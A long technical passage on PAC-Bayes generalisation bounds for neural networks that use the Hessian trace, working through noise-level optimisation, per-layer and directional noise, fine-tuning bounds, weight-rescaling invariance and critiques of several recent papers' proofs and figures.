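Uniform convergence of gradients is one way to make $\kappa_n$ small. On a convex set of weights, $\kappa_n$ is at most twice the largest value of $\|\nabla L_D(w)-\nabla L_S(w)\|$. This is still a worst case over the whole set, but the difference between the two gradients can shrink with more data even if both are large. For linear regression with bounded weights and data, Beck and colleagues prove a version in which the factor multiplying the transport cost falls like $1/n$.

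The Wasserstein distance has an advantage over the KL divergence when the noise is small. For two Gaussians with equal variance $\sigma^2$ whose centres are 10 apart, $W_1$ is 10 at every noise level, while the KL divergence is 5,000 at $\sigma=0.1$ and grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero. But with 10,000 examples, the Wasserstein bound is tighter at $\sigma=0.1$ only if $\kappa_n$ is below about 0.025.

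Beck and colleagues also state a bound for Wasserstein-$p$ distances with $p>1$, but it assumes that the loss changes by at most a constant times $\|w-w'\|^p$ between $w$ and $w'$. On a convex set of weights, this is true only if the loss is the same for every $w$, because dividing the straight path from $w$ to $w'$ into $N$ equal steps limits the total change to a multiple of $N^{1-p}$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. The condition can hold on a finite grid of weights, such as the one in their regression experiment.

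In another experiment, they trained a small network to extract features from handwritten digits, froze it, and fitted a linear classifier to distinguish threes from fives. They then moved the posterior's centre in a straight line from the prior's centre towards the trained weights. The KL bound was tighter than the transport bounds for the first 80% of the way, and looser after that.

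## How does the trace of the Hessian enter a bound?

To second order, adding Gaussian noise to the weights raises the average training loss by half the noise variance times the Hessian trace. The trace enters a PAC-Bayes bound through this increase.

### From noise to curvature

Let $w$ be the trained weights and $u$ a noise vector whose $p$ coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. If $H$ is the loss Hessian at $w$, Taylor's formula gives

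$$L_S(w+u)=L_S(w)+\nabla L_S(w)^\top u+\tfrac12u^\top Hu+r(u),$$

where $r(u)$ is the remainder. Now average over the noise. The gradient term disappears because every coordinate of $u$ has mean zero, so $w$ need not be a minimum. The curvature term is a sum of products $H_{jk}u_ju_k$. The average of $u_ju_k$ is $\sigma^2$ if $j=k$ and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal of $H$ remains:

$$\mathbb{E}_u L_S(w+u)=L_S(w)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H+\mathbb{E}_u\,r(u).$$

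In the two-weight network with $w=(2,3)$ and trace 26, noise $(a,b)$ changes the output from 6 to $6+3a+2b+ab$. The average squared error is exactly $13\sigma^2+\sigma^4$, where the first term is $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace. At $\sigma=0.1$ this term is 0.13 and the remainder is 0.0001.

In larger networks the remainder is much harder to limit. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) uses the standard limit $|r(u)|\le\rho\|u\|^3/6$, where $\rho$ is a Lipschitz constant of the Hessian. For a million weights and $\sigma=0.06$, the noise vector has length about 60, so this limit is about $36{,}000\rho$. With a trace of 100, the curvature term is only 0.18. The limit on the remainder grows with the number of weights, which does not appear explicitly in the curvature term.

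The true average is usually far smaller than this limit, because the cubic terms of Taylor's formula have opposite signs at $u$ and $-u$ and cancel, which leaves a first term of order $\sigma^4$. A proof must still account for the remainder. *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD* (2026) reports that optimising $\sigma$ in an existing bound, with curvature measured on new data, gave a limit of minus infinity on the generalisation error, and attributes this to the second-order approximation. A negative trace has the same effect in the formula above, because the approximated loss then falls without limit as $\sigma$ grows.

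ReLU networks pose a further problem because the Hessian does not capture kinks. In the five-layer example with the matrix $\operatorname{diag}(10,1)$, changing one weight by 0.001 removes the whole margin, but software that sets the ReLU's slope to zero at the kink computes zero sensitivity to that weight.

### Choosing the noise level

Write $T$ for the trace and $R=\|w-w_0\|$ for the distance from the centre of the prior. Prior and posterior have the same variance, so the KL divergence is $R^2/2\sigma^2$. Substituting this and the expansion into the PAC-Bayes bound, and leaving out the remainder and the confidence term, gives

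$$\mathbb{E}_uL_D(w+u)\lesssim L_S(w)+\frac{\sigma^2T}{2}+\frac{R}{2\sigma\sqrt n}.$$

More noise raises the second term and lowers the third. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma$ to zero gives $\sigma^3=R/(2T\sqrt n)$. At this noise level the KL cost is exactly twice the curvature cost, and together they equal

$$\frac32\,\sigma^2T=3\left(\frac{TR^2}{32\,n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

With 50,000 training examples, the formula gives these values:

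| Trace $T$ | Squared distance $R^2$ | Best $\sigma$ | Curvature cost | KL cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.028 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.061 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.041 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The first bound is vacuous, but the other two are not if the training loss is small. The bound depends on $T$ and $R$ only through the product $TR^2$, so a network that moved farther from its starting point needs a correspondingly flatter minimum to get the same bound. Because of the cube root, dividing the trace by 10 or using eight times as many examples reduces the bound by only about half.

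Leaving out the confidence term makes little difference, because at 95% confidence the term adds only about 9 to a KL divergence that ranges from 2,900 to 63,000 in the table. The best $\sigma$ depends on the trained network, but the prior's $\sigma$ must be fixed in advance. Choosing $\sigma$ from a preset grid of 100 values solves this and adds only $\ln100\approx4.6$ to the divergence.

The theorem also requires a loss between 0 and 1, and the expansion requires a smooth loss. The error rate is between 0 and 1, but its second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. For a classifier, we can apply the theorem to the error rate and then expand the cross-entropy. A misclassified example has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2$, so the noisy training error is at most the noisy cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$. The formula then contains the cross-entropy training loss and the trace of its Hessian,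 both divided by $\ln 2$.

The same trade-off affects networks that have to run with noisy weights. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound in which more training noise raises the training loss but reduces a term containing $\|w\|^2/\sigma^2$. The tightest bound can therefore come from training with more noise than the weights will have in use.

### The linear form and its faster rate

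The cube root comes from the square root around the KL divergence in the PAC-Bayes theorem. Another standard version has no square root. For any fixed $a$ between 0 and 1, and a loss between 0 and 1, it guarantees with probability at least $1-\delta$ that

$$\mathbb{E}_uL_D(w+u)\le\frac1a\left(\mathbb{E}_uL_S(w+u)+\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln(1/\delta)}{2(1-a)n}\right).$$

The KL cost now falls like $1/\sigma^2$ instead of $1/\sigma$. Balancing it against $\sigma^2T/2$ gives, for zero training loss and again without the confidence term and the remainder,

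$$\frac{R}{a}\sqrt{\frac{T}{2(1-a)n}},$$

which is smallest at $a=2/3$, where it equals about $1.84\sqrt{TR^2/n}$. Halving this bound takes only four times as many examples, but its constant is larger. For the three cases in the table it gives 2.60, 0.82 and 0.26. The linear form becomes the tighter of the two once $n$ exceeds $54\,TR^2$.

The faster rate depends on a training loss near zero, because the factor $1/a$ also multiplies that loss. With a training loss of 0.1 and $a=2/3$, the bound cannot fall below 0.15. Moving $a$ towards 1 as the sample grows removes this floor, but the rest of the bound then shrinks at a cube-root rate again, like $(L_S(w)\,TR^2/n)^{1/3}$.

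### Different noise in different directions

Equal noise in every direction is wasteful if the loss is steep in some directions and flat in others. Suppose the $j$-th eigenvector of the Hessian has curvature $h_j\ge0$, training moved the weights by $v_j$ along it, and the noise there has variance $s_j$. The curvature cost is $\frac12\sum_jh_js_j$ and the divergence is $\frac12\sum_jv_j^2/s_j$. The best $s_j$ is proportional to $|v_j|/\sqrt{h_j}$, and it changes the key product from

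$$TR^2=\Big(\sum_jh_j\Big)\Big(\sum_jv_j^2\Big)\quad\text{to}\quad\Big(\sum_j|v_j|\sqrt{h_j}\Big)^2,$$

which is never larger. For example, let ten directions have curvature 10 and all others 0, and let training move the weights by 0.1 in each of 10,000 directions, including those ten. Then $T=100$ and $R^2=100$, but the new product is 10 instead of 10,000. The first formula's bound falls from 0.55 to 0.055.

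This calculation is not yet a guarantee, because the prior must have the same variances, but we know $v_j$ and $h_j$ only after training. Choosing one of ten noise levels in each of the 10,000 directions would add about 23,000 to the divergence. That alone would add 0.48 to the bound, even if we knew the directions in advance.

Choosing one noise level per layer is much cheaper. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, let the prior choose each layer's noise level from the numbers that a computer can represent. For 32-bit numbers this adds about 22 to the divergence per layer. Minimising over the noise levels leaves a quantity proportional to

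$$\sum_l\|W_l\|_F\sqrt{T_l},$$

where $T_l$ is the trace for layer $l$ alone. The weight norm appears because their prior has its centre at zero; for a prior centred at $w_0$, the layer's distance from $w_0$ takes its place. If one of two layers has trace 99 and squared distance 1, and the other has trace 1 and squared distance 99, separate noise levels reduce the bound from 0.55 to about 0.19, before the small cost of choosing them. Tsuzuku and colleagues go on to vary the noise by row and column of each matrix. This costs more, but it also protects the measure against rescaling of the weights.

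Another solution keeps the prior's noise equal in all directions and shapes only the posterior, which may depend on the data. Let the prior have variance $\sigma_P^2$ and let $\mu=2(1-a)n$. For the linear form, the best posterior variance along direction $j$ is $1/(1/\sigma_P^2+\mu h_j)$. With zero training loss, the bound becomes

$$\frac{1}{2a\mu}\left(\frac{R^2}{\sigma_P^2}+\sum_j\ln\big(1+\mu\sigma_P^2h_j\big)\right).$$

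Flat directions add nothing to the sum, so it need not grow with the number of weights. Sharp directions add only the logarithm of their curvature. With $n=50{,}000$, $R^2=100$, $a=2/3$ and $\sigma_P=0.1$, ten directions of curvature 10 give a bound of 0.23, and 100,000 directions of curvature 0.001 give 0.87. The trace is 100 in both cases, and equal noise in every direction gives a bound of 0.82 in both. When the noise can adapt, the bound depends on how the trace is divided among directions as well as on its size. The gain also depends on the flat directions staying flat at a distance of about 0.1, which the Hessian at a single point can't establish.

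*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives a bound of this kind. Its posterior has the inverse covariance $\alpha I+\beta J^\top J$, where $J$ is the parameter Jacobian stacked over the training examples, so the noise is smallest in the directions that most affect the outputs. To make the bound easier to read, the paper replaces the sum of logarithms with $r\ln(1+c\lambda_{\max})/n$, where $r$ counts the non-zero eigenvalues of $J^\top J$, $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest, and $c$ is a constant. A large network with $k$ outputs can have $r=nk$, so $r/n$ is at least 1 and the simplified form is of little use. The original sum is better if most of the eigenvalues are tiny.

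The bounds by Yi and colleagues also vary the noise by direction. They still contain the product of spectral norms because the proof uses it to bound each layer's Jacobian.

### A layer-by-layer bound for fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, in which a network already trained on one task trains further on another, suits this approach well. The pretrained weights do not depend on the new data, so they can serve as the centre of the prior, and the distance $R$ is often small. Ju, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Deep Neural Networks with Hessian-based Generalization Guarantees*, study this case with separate noise for each layer. Let $v_i$ be the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights of layer $i$, and let $H_i^+(x,y)$ be that layer's Hessian at one example with its negative eigenvalues set to zero. For a network with $m$ layers and a loss between 0 and $C$, their theorem says that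 with probability at least 0.99,

$$L_D(w)\le(1+\epsilon)\left(L_S(w)+\sum_{i=1}^m\sqrt{\frac{C\,\max_{(x,y)}v_i^\top H_i^+(x,y)\,v_i}{n}}\right)+\xi,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small fixed number and $\xi$ is an error term that shrinks like $n^{-3/4}$. If each $v_i$ has length at most $\alpha_i$, we can replace $v_i^\top H_i^+v_i$ with $\alpha_i^2$ times the trace of $H_i^+$.

The proof combines the linear PAC-Bayes form with the second-order expansion. It uses the expansion twice, once to add noise to the training loss and once to remove it from the expected loss on new data, so the result covers the fine-tuned network itself. The two curvature terms nearly cancel when $a$ is close to 1. This is why the bound can have the faster $1/\sqrt n$ rate while multiplying the training loss by only $1+\epsilon$. (Ju and colleagues leave out the factor of one half in the expansion, which affects only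 the constants.)

The cancellation requires the training Hessian to be close to its average over new data. Ju and colleagues prove this for all weights in a ball by covering the ball with a finite grid. To extend the result from the grid points to the rest of the ball, they need the Hessian to change slowly, so they assume that the activations and the loss are twice differentiable, with Lipschitz first and second derivatives. These assumptions allow smooth activations such as tanh and GELU but exclude ReLU.

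One step of the proof is doubtful. The covariance that produces $v_i^\top H_i^+v_i$ adds noise only along the line between the pretrained and fine-tuned weights. The prior must have the same covariance, but nobody knows this line until fine-tuning has finished. Ju and colleagues describe the covariance as fixed, yet their formula for it contains $v_i$. The trace version is easier to justify because it can use equal noise within each layer, at a level that depends only on a distance limit and a maximum trace set in advance.

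Worst-case quantities also remain in $\xi$. The proof bounds the Taylor remainder using a Lipschitz constant for the Hessian that contains the cube of the product of all layer widths and all spectral norms. For five layers of width 1,000 with spectral norm 2, inputs of norm 1 and activation constants of 1, the factor in front of the remainder exceeds $10^{62}$. A rate of $n^{-3/4}$ cannot offset this factor at any realistic sample size.

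Ju and colleagues computed their bound for two fine-tuned models. For ResNet-50, it was 2.26 on CIFAR-10 and 7.23 on CIFAR-100, both image datasets. For BERT, a language model, it was 3.83 on MRPC (deciding whether two sentences mean the same) and 9.71 on SST-2 (classifying the sentiment of film reviews). On the two image datasets, six earlier norm and margin bounds ranged from about $1.6\times10^6$, for the compression bound by Arora and colleagues, to $2.7\times10^{69}$.

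The improvement is very large, but the values are not yet useful guarantees. They cannot include $\xi$ with the constants from the proof. The maximum over the data distribution is also unknown, and Ju and colleagues replaced it with the maximum over the training and test sets together, so the values partly depend on the test data whose loss the bound should predict. The values are also large. If the loss is cross-entropy, guessing uniformly gives a loss of 2.30 on CIFAR-10, 4.61 on CIFAR-100 and 0.69 on the two-class text tasks, and only the CIFAR-10 value is slightly below the corresponding figure.

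Ju and colleagues also checked the expansion by adding noise to fine-tuned networks 500 times at each of eleven noise levels. They report a relative error within 3%, but this error sums squared errors over all the levels, so the largest losses dominate it. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, the loss rose by 5.03 at $\sigma=0.02$, close to the predicted 4.97. At $\sigma=0.01$ it rose by 0.39, well below the predicted 1.24. The smaller noise levels matter more for a bound, because a bound is not useful if the noise raises the loss by 5.

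A year later, in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*, the same three researchers (Zhang, Li and Ju, 2023) proved a bound of order $\sqrt{\alpha r^2/n}$. Here $r$ is the radius of the region around the pretrained weights that fine-tuning may explore, and $\alpha$ is an upper limit on the Hessian trace for every network in that region and every possible example, including unseen ones. The new bound avoids a noise covariance that depends on the fine-tuned weights, but it uses a maximum trace over many networks instead of the trace at one. In the new experiments, $\sigma^2/2$ times the trace matched the average rise in training loss to within 3%.

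Zhang and colleagues also use the expansion for training. At each step they average the gradients at $w+u$ and $w-u$. The first-order terms cancel, which reduces the random variation that obscures the effect of curvature. This training method cut the trace by 15.8%. All else equal, a bound that grows like the square root of the trace would fall by about 8%.

### Transformers that learn Boolean functions

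If a function is simple enough to build into a network by hand, one can calculate the trace instead of measuring it. Lintilhac and Shaikh do this for transformers that read a string of bits. The target function is a positively weighted sum of $\omega$ parities, each of which is 1 if a particular set of $D$ bits contains an even number of ones and 0 otherwise.

Their hand-built transformer has two attention layers with a small ReLU network between them. The first attention layer averages the bits in each set, the ReLU network looks up whether the number of ones is even, and the second attention layer adds up the results. Because the transformer computes the target exactly, its Hessian trace depends only on the parameter Jacobian. Lintilhac and Shaikh show that the trace is at most $2G$, where

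$$G=4+4\omega\,(2+D+32D^2+32D^3).$$

A parity of more bits needs a function that switches between 0 and 1 more often over the same range, so its output is more sensitive to the weights. For ten parities of two bits each, $G=15{,}524$.

Lintilhac and Shaikh then extend the guarantee from the hand-built transformer to a trained network. They consider an idealised learner that minimises the training loss plus multiples of the weight norm and the trace. Minimising this sum could still give a larger trace in exchange for a smaller norm, so the theorem also assumes that the learner fits the training data perfectly, and that neither its weight norm nor its average trace under noise exceeds that of the hand-built transformer. In their experiments, the trained transformers had norms and traces about 100 times smaller than the hand-built ones. This supports the assumption for the small problems they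 tested, but does not show that ordinary training always meets it.

Unlike a derivation that drops the remainder, theirs keeps it in exact form:

$$\mathbb{E}_u\,r(u)=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_u\Big[u^\top\big(H(w+\zeta)-H(w)\big)u\Big],$$

where $H(w)$ is the Hessian at $w$ and $w+\zeta$ is a point between $w$ and $w+u$ that depends on the noise. The purely mathematical version of the bound limits this term by the largest possible eigenvalue of the change in the Hessian times the average squared length of the noise, $p\sigma^2$. It treats every one of the $p$ directions as if it were the worst one. As a result, the bound becomes non-vacuous only with about 2 billion examples.

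Lintilhac and Shaikh also give a partly measured version. They add noise to the hand-built transformer, recompute the trace, and use the largest change in the trace among ten random target functions. They report that this version is already non-vacuous at 8,192 examples for ten parities of two bits in 20-bit strings. The two versions differ only in how they treat the remainder, so the worst-case limit on the remainder accounts for the whole factor of roughly 250,000 in the number of examples required. However, the measured change is an estimate from a few functions and noise draws, not a proved limit.

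The claim about 8,192 examples needs some care. Their explicit formula without any remainder, optimised over $\sigma$, is

$$3\left(\frac{G\,\Sigma^2B}{4n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $B\approx1{,}304$ limits the squared weight norm and $\Sigma=0.01$ describes how much the loss varies between inputs. At 8,192 examples this gives 1.19. At a million it gives 0.24, and the measured remainder raises that to 0.33. A norm-based bound by Edelman and colleagues gives 1.01 at a million examples, but it shrinks faster as the sample grows. The norm limits in the proof require the squared weights of the parities to sum to at most 1. For such a function, always answering with its average value has an expected squared error of at most 0.25, so even 0.33 is no better than this trivial answer.

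The value of $\Sigma$ is a larger problem. Lintilhac and Shaikh estimated it from trained transformers, found values between 0.01 and 0.1, and used the smallest. With $\Sigma=0.1$, the bound of 0.24 would become 1.11. The PAC-Bayes proof also requires a value that holds for networks drawn from the prior, just as the moment term of Gat and colleagues depends on random networks. This prior is centred at zero with very little noise, so its networks output almost zero and their loss is close to the square of the target. For ten equally weighted two-bit parities on separate bits, that square has a standard deviation of about 1.6. With $\Sigma=1.6$, the bound at a million examples would be about 7.

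Lintilhac and Shaikh use the formula for $G$, which does not depend on $\Sigma$, to study chain of thought, in which a transformer writes down intermediate results. Computing the parity of 20 bits in one pass gives $G\approx1.1$ million, whereas one step of the chain, which combines two bits, gives $G=1{,}556$. Their upper limit on the error grows exponentially with the length of the string for the single pass and only linearly for the chain. This fits the observation that transformers learn long parities more easily in steps. But comparing the two limits does not prove that the steps make learning easier, because the true error of the single pass might be far below its limit.

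## Can rescaling the weights make the Hessian trace meaningless?

Two ReLU networks can compute the same function but have very different Hessian traces. For any $\alpha>0$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(\alpha z)=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, so in a network without biases we can multiply one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$ without changing any output. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to argue that flatness, as usually defined, can't explain why some networks generalise better than others.

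### One function, many traces

Take the network $f(x)=abx$ with one training example, $x=1$ and $y=1$, and the loss $(ab-1)^2/2$. Wherever $ab=1$, the function is $f(x)=x$, the loss is zero and the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}b^2&1\\1&a^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with trace $a^2+b^2$. The trace is 2 for $a=b=1$ and 100.01 for $a=10$, $b=0.1$, and a larger $a$ makes it as large as we like.

In general, if two layers have traces $T_1$ and $T_2$, rescaling changes their sum to $T_1/\alpha^2+\alpha^2T_2$. This has no upper limit, but it cannot fall below $2\sqrt{T_1T_2}$. Rescaling can therefore make any network look sharp, but it can't make every network look flat. Weight normalisation removes the lower limit for some of the weights. It uses only the direction of a vector $v$, so doubling $v$ divides the curvature with respect to $v$ by four. (Weights followed by batch normalisation have a similar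 freedom.)

Other definitions of flatness have the same problem. One is the largest rise in the loss within a fixed distance. Bringing the output to zero takes a step of length 1 from $(1,1)$, but only 0.1 from $(10,0.1)$. Another is the volume of the connected region where the loss stays low. This region follows the whole curve $ab=1$ and has infinite area, so by this definition all the minima are equally flat. Counting sharp directions doesn't help much either. Dinh and colleagues show that in deeper networks, rescaling can make the non-zero eigenvalues arbitrarily large, with at most as many exceptions as there are weights in the smallest layer.

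### Flat networks that overfit

The layer-rescaling argument shows only that sharp networks can generalise well. With cross-entropy loss, flat networks can also generalise badly. If a classifier gets an example right, scaling up its outputs makes it more confident, and the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs falls exponentially.

With two classes and the same example, the cross-entropy loss of the network $abx$ is $\ln(1+e^{-ab})$. Its Hessian trace is $q(1-q)(a^2+b^2)$, where $q$ is the predicted probability of the correct class. For $a=b=1$ the trace is 0.39. For $a=b=\sqrt{10}$ the output is 10 and the trace is 0.0009, although the two networks agree on the class of every input. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, larger outputs also reduce the loss, so training increases them.

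This happens even if the labels are random. Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, take $n$ equally spaced inputs between $-1$ and 1 with arbitrary labels. They construct a network with one hidden layer whose output is $\gamma$ for every positive example and $-\gamma$ for every negative one. The largest Hessian eigenvalue is at most of order

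$$(n^2\gamma+1)\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

For 100 examples, ignoring the constant, this is about 0.0004 at $\gamma=20$ and 0.00000003 at $\gamma=30$. The trace also vanishes, because it is at most the largest eigenvalue times the number of weights. So a bound that depended only on the training loss and the trace, and shrank to zero with them, would be false. Earlier work had shown that in the corresponding problem with squared loss, every network that fits all the noisy labels is sharp.

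Qiao and Wang restore a guarantee by limiting the size of the weights, which rules out very large outputs. They also show that flatness still makes the function smoother at inputs where the network is uncertain, because $q(1-q)$ is not tiny there. A guarantee based on this also requires assuming that the network already generalises to some extent.

Tsuzuku and colleagues change the loss instead. Before computing the cross-entropy, they divide the class scores for each example by their standard deviation across classes, so scaling all the outputs doesn't change the loss. This works only with three or more classes. With two, the normalised scores always differ by 2, so the loss takes only two values and its Hessian is zero away from the decision boundary.

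### How far the prior helps

The simplified PAC-Bayes bounds in the previous section depend on the product $TR^2$, where $T$ is the trace and $R$ the distance from the centre of the prior. With a prior centred at zero, $R^2=a^2+b^2$ in the squared-loss example, so $TR^2$ rises from 4 at $(1,1)$ to about 10,002 at $(10,0.1)$. The cube-root bound becomes about 14 times larger and the linear one 50 times larger. The distance term therefore amplifies the effect of rescaling on the trace.

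The PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, so it is still true for both copies, and we can rescale a network after training and use whichever copy gives the smallest bound. Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, rescale the noise together with the weights, so the noisy networks make exactly the same predictions as before and only the KL divergence changes. With a Gaussian prior centred at zero, the divergence is strictly convex in the logarithms of the scaling factors, so adjusting one hidden unit at a time leads to the single best solution. On fully connected networks for MNIST and a convolutional network with 5.2 million weights for CIFAR-10, this typically cut the divergence to a quarter and halved the bound, and some vacuous bounds became non-vacuous.

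If the prior is centred at the starting weights, the distance can fall while the trace rises. Suppose training starts at $(10,0)$ and ends at $(10,0.1)$. The trace is 100.01, but the squared distance is only 0.01, so $TR^2$ is about 1. The flatter copy at $(1,1)$ is a squared distance of 82 from the same start, so its $TR^2$ is 164 and its bound is worse.

Under cross-entropy, the distance term doesn't fix the simplified formula. Going from $a=b=1$ to $a=b=\sqrt{10}$ raises $R^2$ from 2 to 20, but the trace falls so fast that $TR^2$ drops from 0.79 to 0.018. With 50,000 examples, the formula then gives a noise level of $\sigma\approx2.2$, not much smaller than the weights, which are about 3.2. The predicted rise in loss is 0.002, but the actual average rise is at least 0.1. This is because exactly one of the two weights changes sign in about 14% of draws, and the network then gets the example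 wrong, with a loss of at least $\ln2$. The PAC-Bayes bound remains reliable if we measure the noisy training loss directly, but not if we estimate it from the trace.

### Separate noise for each layer

Normalised flatness, which Tsuzuku and colleagues obtain by giving each layer its own noise level, removes the effect of layer rescaling. To derive it, let $s_l$ be the noise variance in layer $l$, with weights $W_l$ and trace $T_l$, and centre the prior at zero. In the linear form of the PAC-Bayes bound, the curvature and KL costs are proportional to

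$$\sum_l\left(\frac{s_lT_l}{2}+\frac{\|W_l\|_F^2}{2\mu s_l}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is proportional to the number of examples. Setting the derivative with respect to $s_l$ to zero gives $s_l=\|W_l\|_F/\sqrt{\mu T_l}$. The two costs are then equal, and the sum becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt\mu}\sum_l\|W_l\|_F\sqrt{T_l}.$$

Scaling a layer by $\alpha$ multiplies $\|W_l\|_F$ by $\alpha$ and divides $\sqrt{T_l}$ by $\alpha$, so their product stays the same. In the squared-loss example, the sum of these products over layers is $|a||b|+|b||a|=2$ wherever $ab=1$.

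Using equal noise in every layer and choosing the best rescaled copy gives the same result. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the smallest value of $TR^2$ over all layer rescalings is the square of $\sum_l\|W_l\|_F\sqrt{T_l}$. In the example, the minimum is $2^2=4$, attained at $(1,1)$.

This measure still changes if we rescale a single hidden unit, multiplying its incoming weights by $\alpha$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $\alpha$. Suppose a network has two hidden units and all four weights equal 1. For $x=1$, the label 2 and the loss $(f(x)-2)^2/2$, the measure equals 4. Changing the first unit's weights from $(1,1)$ to $(10,0.1)$ leaves the function unchanged but raises the measure to 20.2.

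Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore give each row and each column of a weight matrix its own scale, and set each weight's noise level to the product of its row and column scales. The best scales have no simple formula, but the problem is convex in their logarithms, so gradient descent can find them. In the example, the measure stays at 4 however we rescale the units.

The extra noise levels loosen the bound. A network with five layers of width 1,000 has about 10,000 rows and columns. Each one's scale adds about 22 to the KL divergence, the same as for a layer, so together they add about 220,000. With 50,000 examples, this alone adds about 1.5 to a standard PAC-Bayes bound, which makes it vacuous. The method by Rouchouse and colleagues avoids this increase because it changes only the posterior. Normalised flatness may still be useful for comparing networks.

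### Moving the features instead of the weights

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, start from small changes to the features that enter one chosen layer. If the features are a vector $\phi$ and the layer's weights are a matrix $W$, then

$$W(\phi+A\phi)=(W+WA)\phi$$

for any square matrix $A$. Changing the features therefore has the same effect as changing the weights, and the size of the weight change is proportional to $W$. This suggests the measure

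$$\kappa=\sum_{s,t}\langle W_s,W_t\rangle\operatorname{tr}H_{st},$$

where $W_s$ is row $s$ of the matrix and $H_{st}$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights in rows $s$ and $t$. For linear regression, $\kappa$ is a constant times the squared weight norm, which is the usual ridge penalty.

At a local minimum, shifting each $m$-dimensional feature vector in a random direction by a fraction $\delta$ of its length raises the average training loss by about $\delta^2\kappa/(2m)$. We can use this to draw conclusions about new data only if new examples have features close to those of training examples and nearby feature vectors have the same label. Petzka and colleagues tested the second condition on synthetic data. When the classes were too close together, relative flatness no longer correlated with the generalisation gap.

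Layer rescaling doesn't change $\kappa$, because the weight products and the Hessian change by factors that cancel. Rescaling individual features does change it, unless we first divide each feature by its standard deviation over the sample. The theorem has "variance" here, but the factors cancel only with the standard deviation. Scaling up the outputs under cross-entropy is still a problem, because it can shrink $\kappa$. In the network $abx$, with the second layer as the chosen layer, $\kappa$ falls from 0.20 to 0.0045 when the output grows from 1 to 10.

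Petzka and colleagues also derive a generalisation bound, but it shrinks only as $n^{-2/(4+m)}$, where $n is the number of examples and $m$ is the number of features. With 100 features and 50,000 examples, this factor is 0.81, and halving it would take about $4.5\times10^{15}$ times as many examples. The rate is slow because the examples have to cover the feature space.

### Dividing by the Fisher information

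A third approach measures the curvature of the loss relative to how fast the network's predicted probabilities change. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, define

$$\mathcal S=\operatorname{tr}(G^{-1}H),\qquad G=\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_w\ln p_w(y|x)\,\nabla_w\ln p_w(y|x)^\top\big],$$

where $G$ is the Fisher information matrix. Rescaling the weights changes $G$ and $H$ in the same way, so the changes cancel in the trace.

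The proof requires $G$ to be invertible, but in a ReLU network it isn't. Moving the weights along a rescaling direction doesn't change the predictions, so $G$ has a zero eigenvalue in that direction. Dinh and colleagues had already pointed out that this symmetry makes such a metric singular.

Leaving out the zero eigenvalues would cause another problem. If the network perfectly fits its data under squared loss, and $p_w$ is the corresponding Gaussian model, $G$ on the training inputs equals the Hessian of half the squared error. The measure then equals the number of non-zero eigenvalues, regardless of their size. For the network $abx$, this number is always 1.

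Ahmed and colleagues also state a PAC-Bayes bound for a network with $p$ weights and a prior of variance $\sigma_0^2$:

$$L_D(w)-L_S(w)\le\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\left(\frac{p^2}{\sigma_0^2\,\mathcal S\,\lambda_{\min}(G)}+\ln\frac1\delta\right)}.$$

They conclude that flatter minima generalise better. But $\mathcal S$ is in the denominator of the formula, so the bound is smaller for a sharper minimum. The bound is also infinite if the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(G)$ is zero.

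The proof has two further errors. It assumes that $z-1-\ln z\le z$ for all $z>0$, where $z$ is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance. This inequality fails for every $z$ below about 0.37; at $z=0.01$, for example, the left side is about 3.6. The step removes the large KL penalty for small noise, so the resulting bound would be smallest at zero noise instead of at the positive noise level the proof uses. A later step needs an upper bound on the curvature term but substitutes a lower bound. The corollary therefore does not support a link between Fisher-based sharpness and generalisation.

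The experiments don't test the exact measure either. They use only the diagonals of $G$ and $H$, and add a small constant to each entry of $G$ to avoid dividing by zero. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is not exactly invariant. In their MNIST runs, the estimate was always about 500 times the ordinary trace, which ranged from 0.4 to 176, so it added almost no information to the trace. This would happen if the added constant were much larger than the entries of $G$.

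### What rescaling leaves unchanged

The network with two hidden units shows how the quantities differ. All its weights start at 1. The second column of numbers gives the quantities after multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10, and the last column gives them after doing this for only one hidden unit.

| Quantity | Original | Layer rescaled | One unit rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
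| Output at $x=1$ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Input Jacobian | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Jacobian norm from hidden layer to output | 1.41 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Product of spectral norms | 2 | 2 | 10.1 |
| Hessian trace | 4 | 200.02 | 102.01 |
| Normalised flatness, by layer | 4 | 4 | 20.2 |
| Normalised flatness, by row and column | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Relative flatness of the second layer, features not standardised | 4 | 4 | 102.01 |

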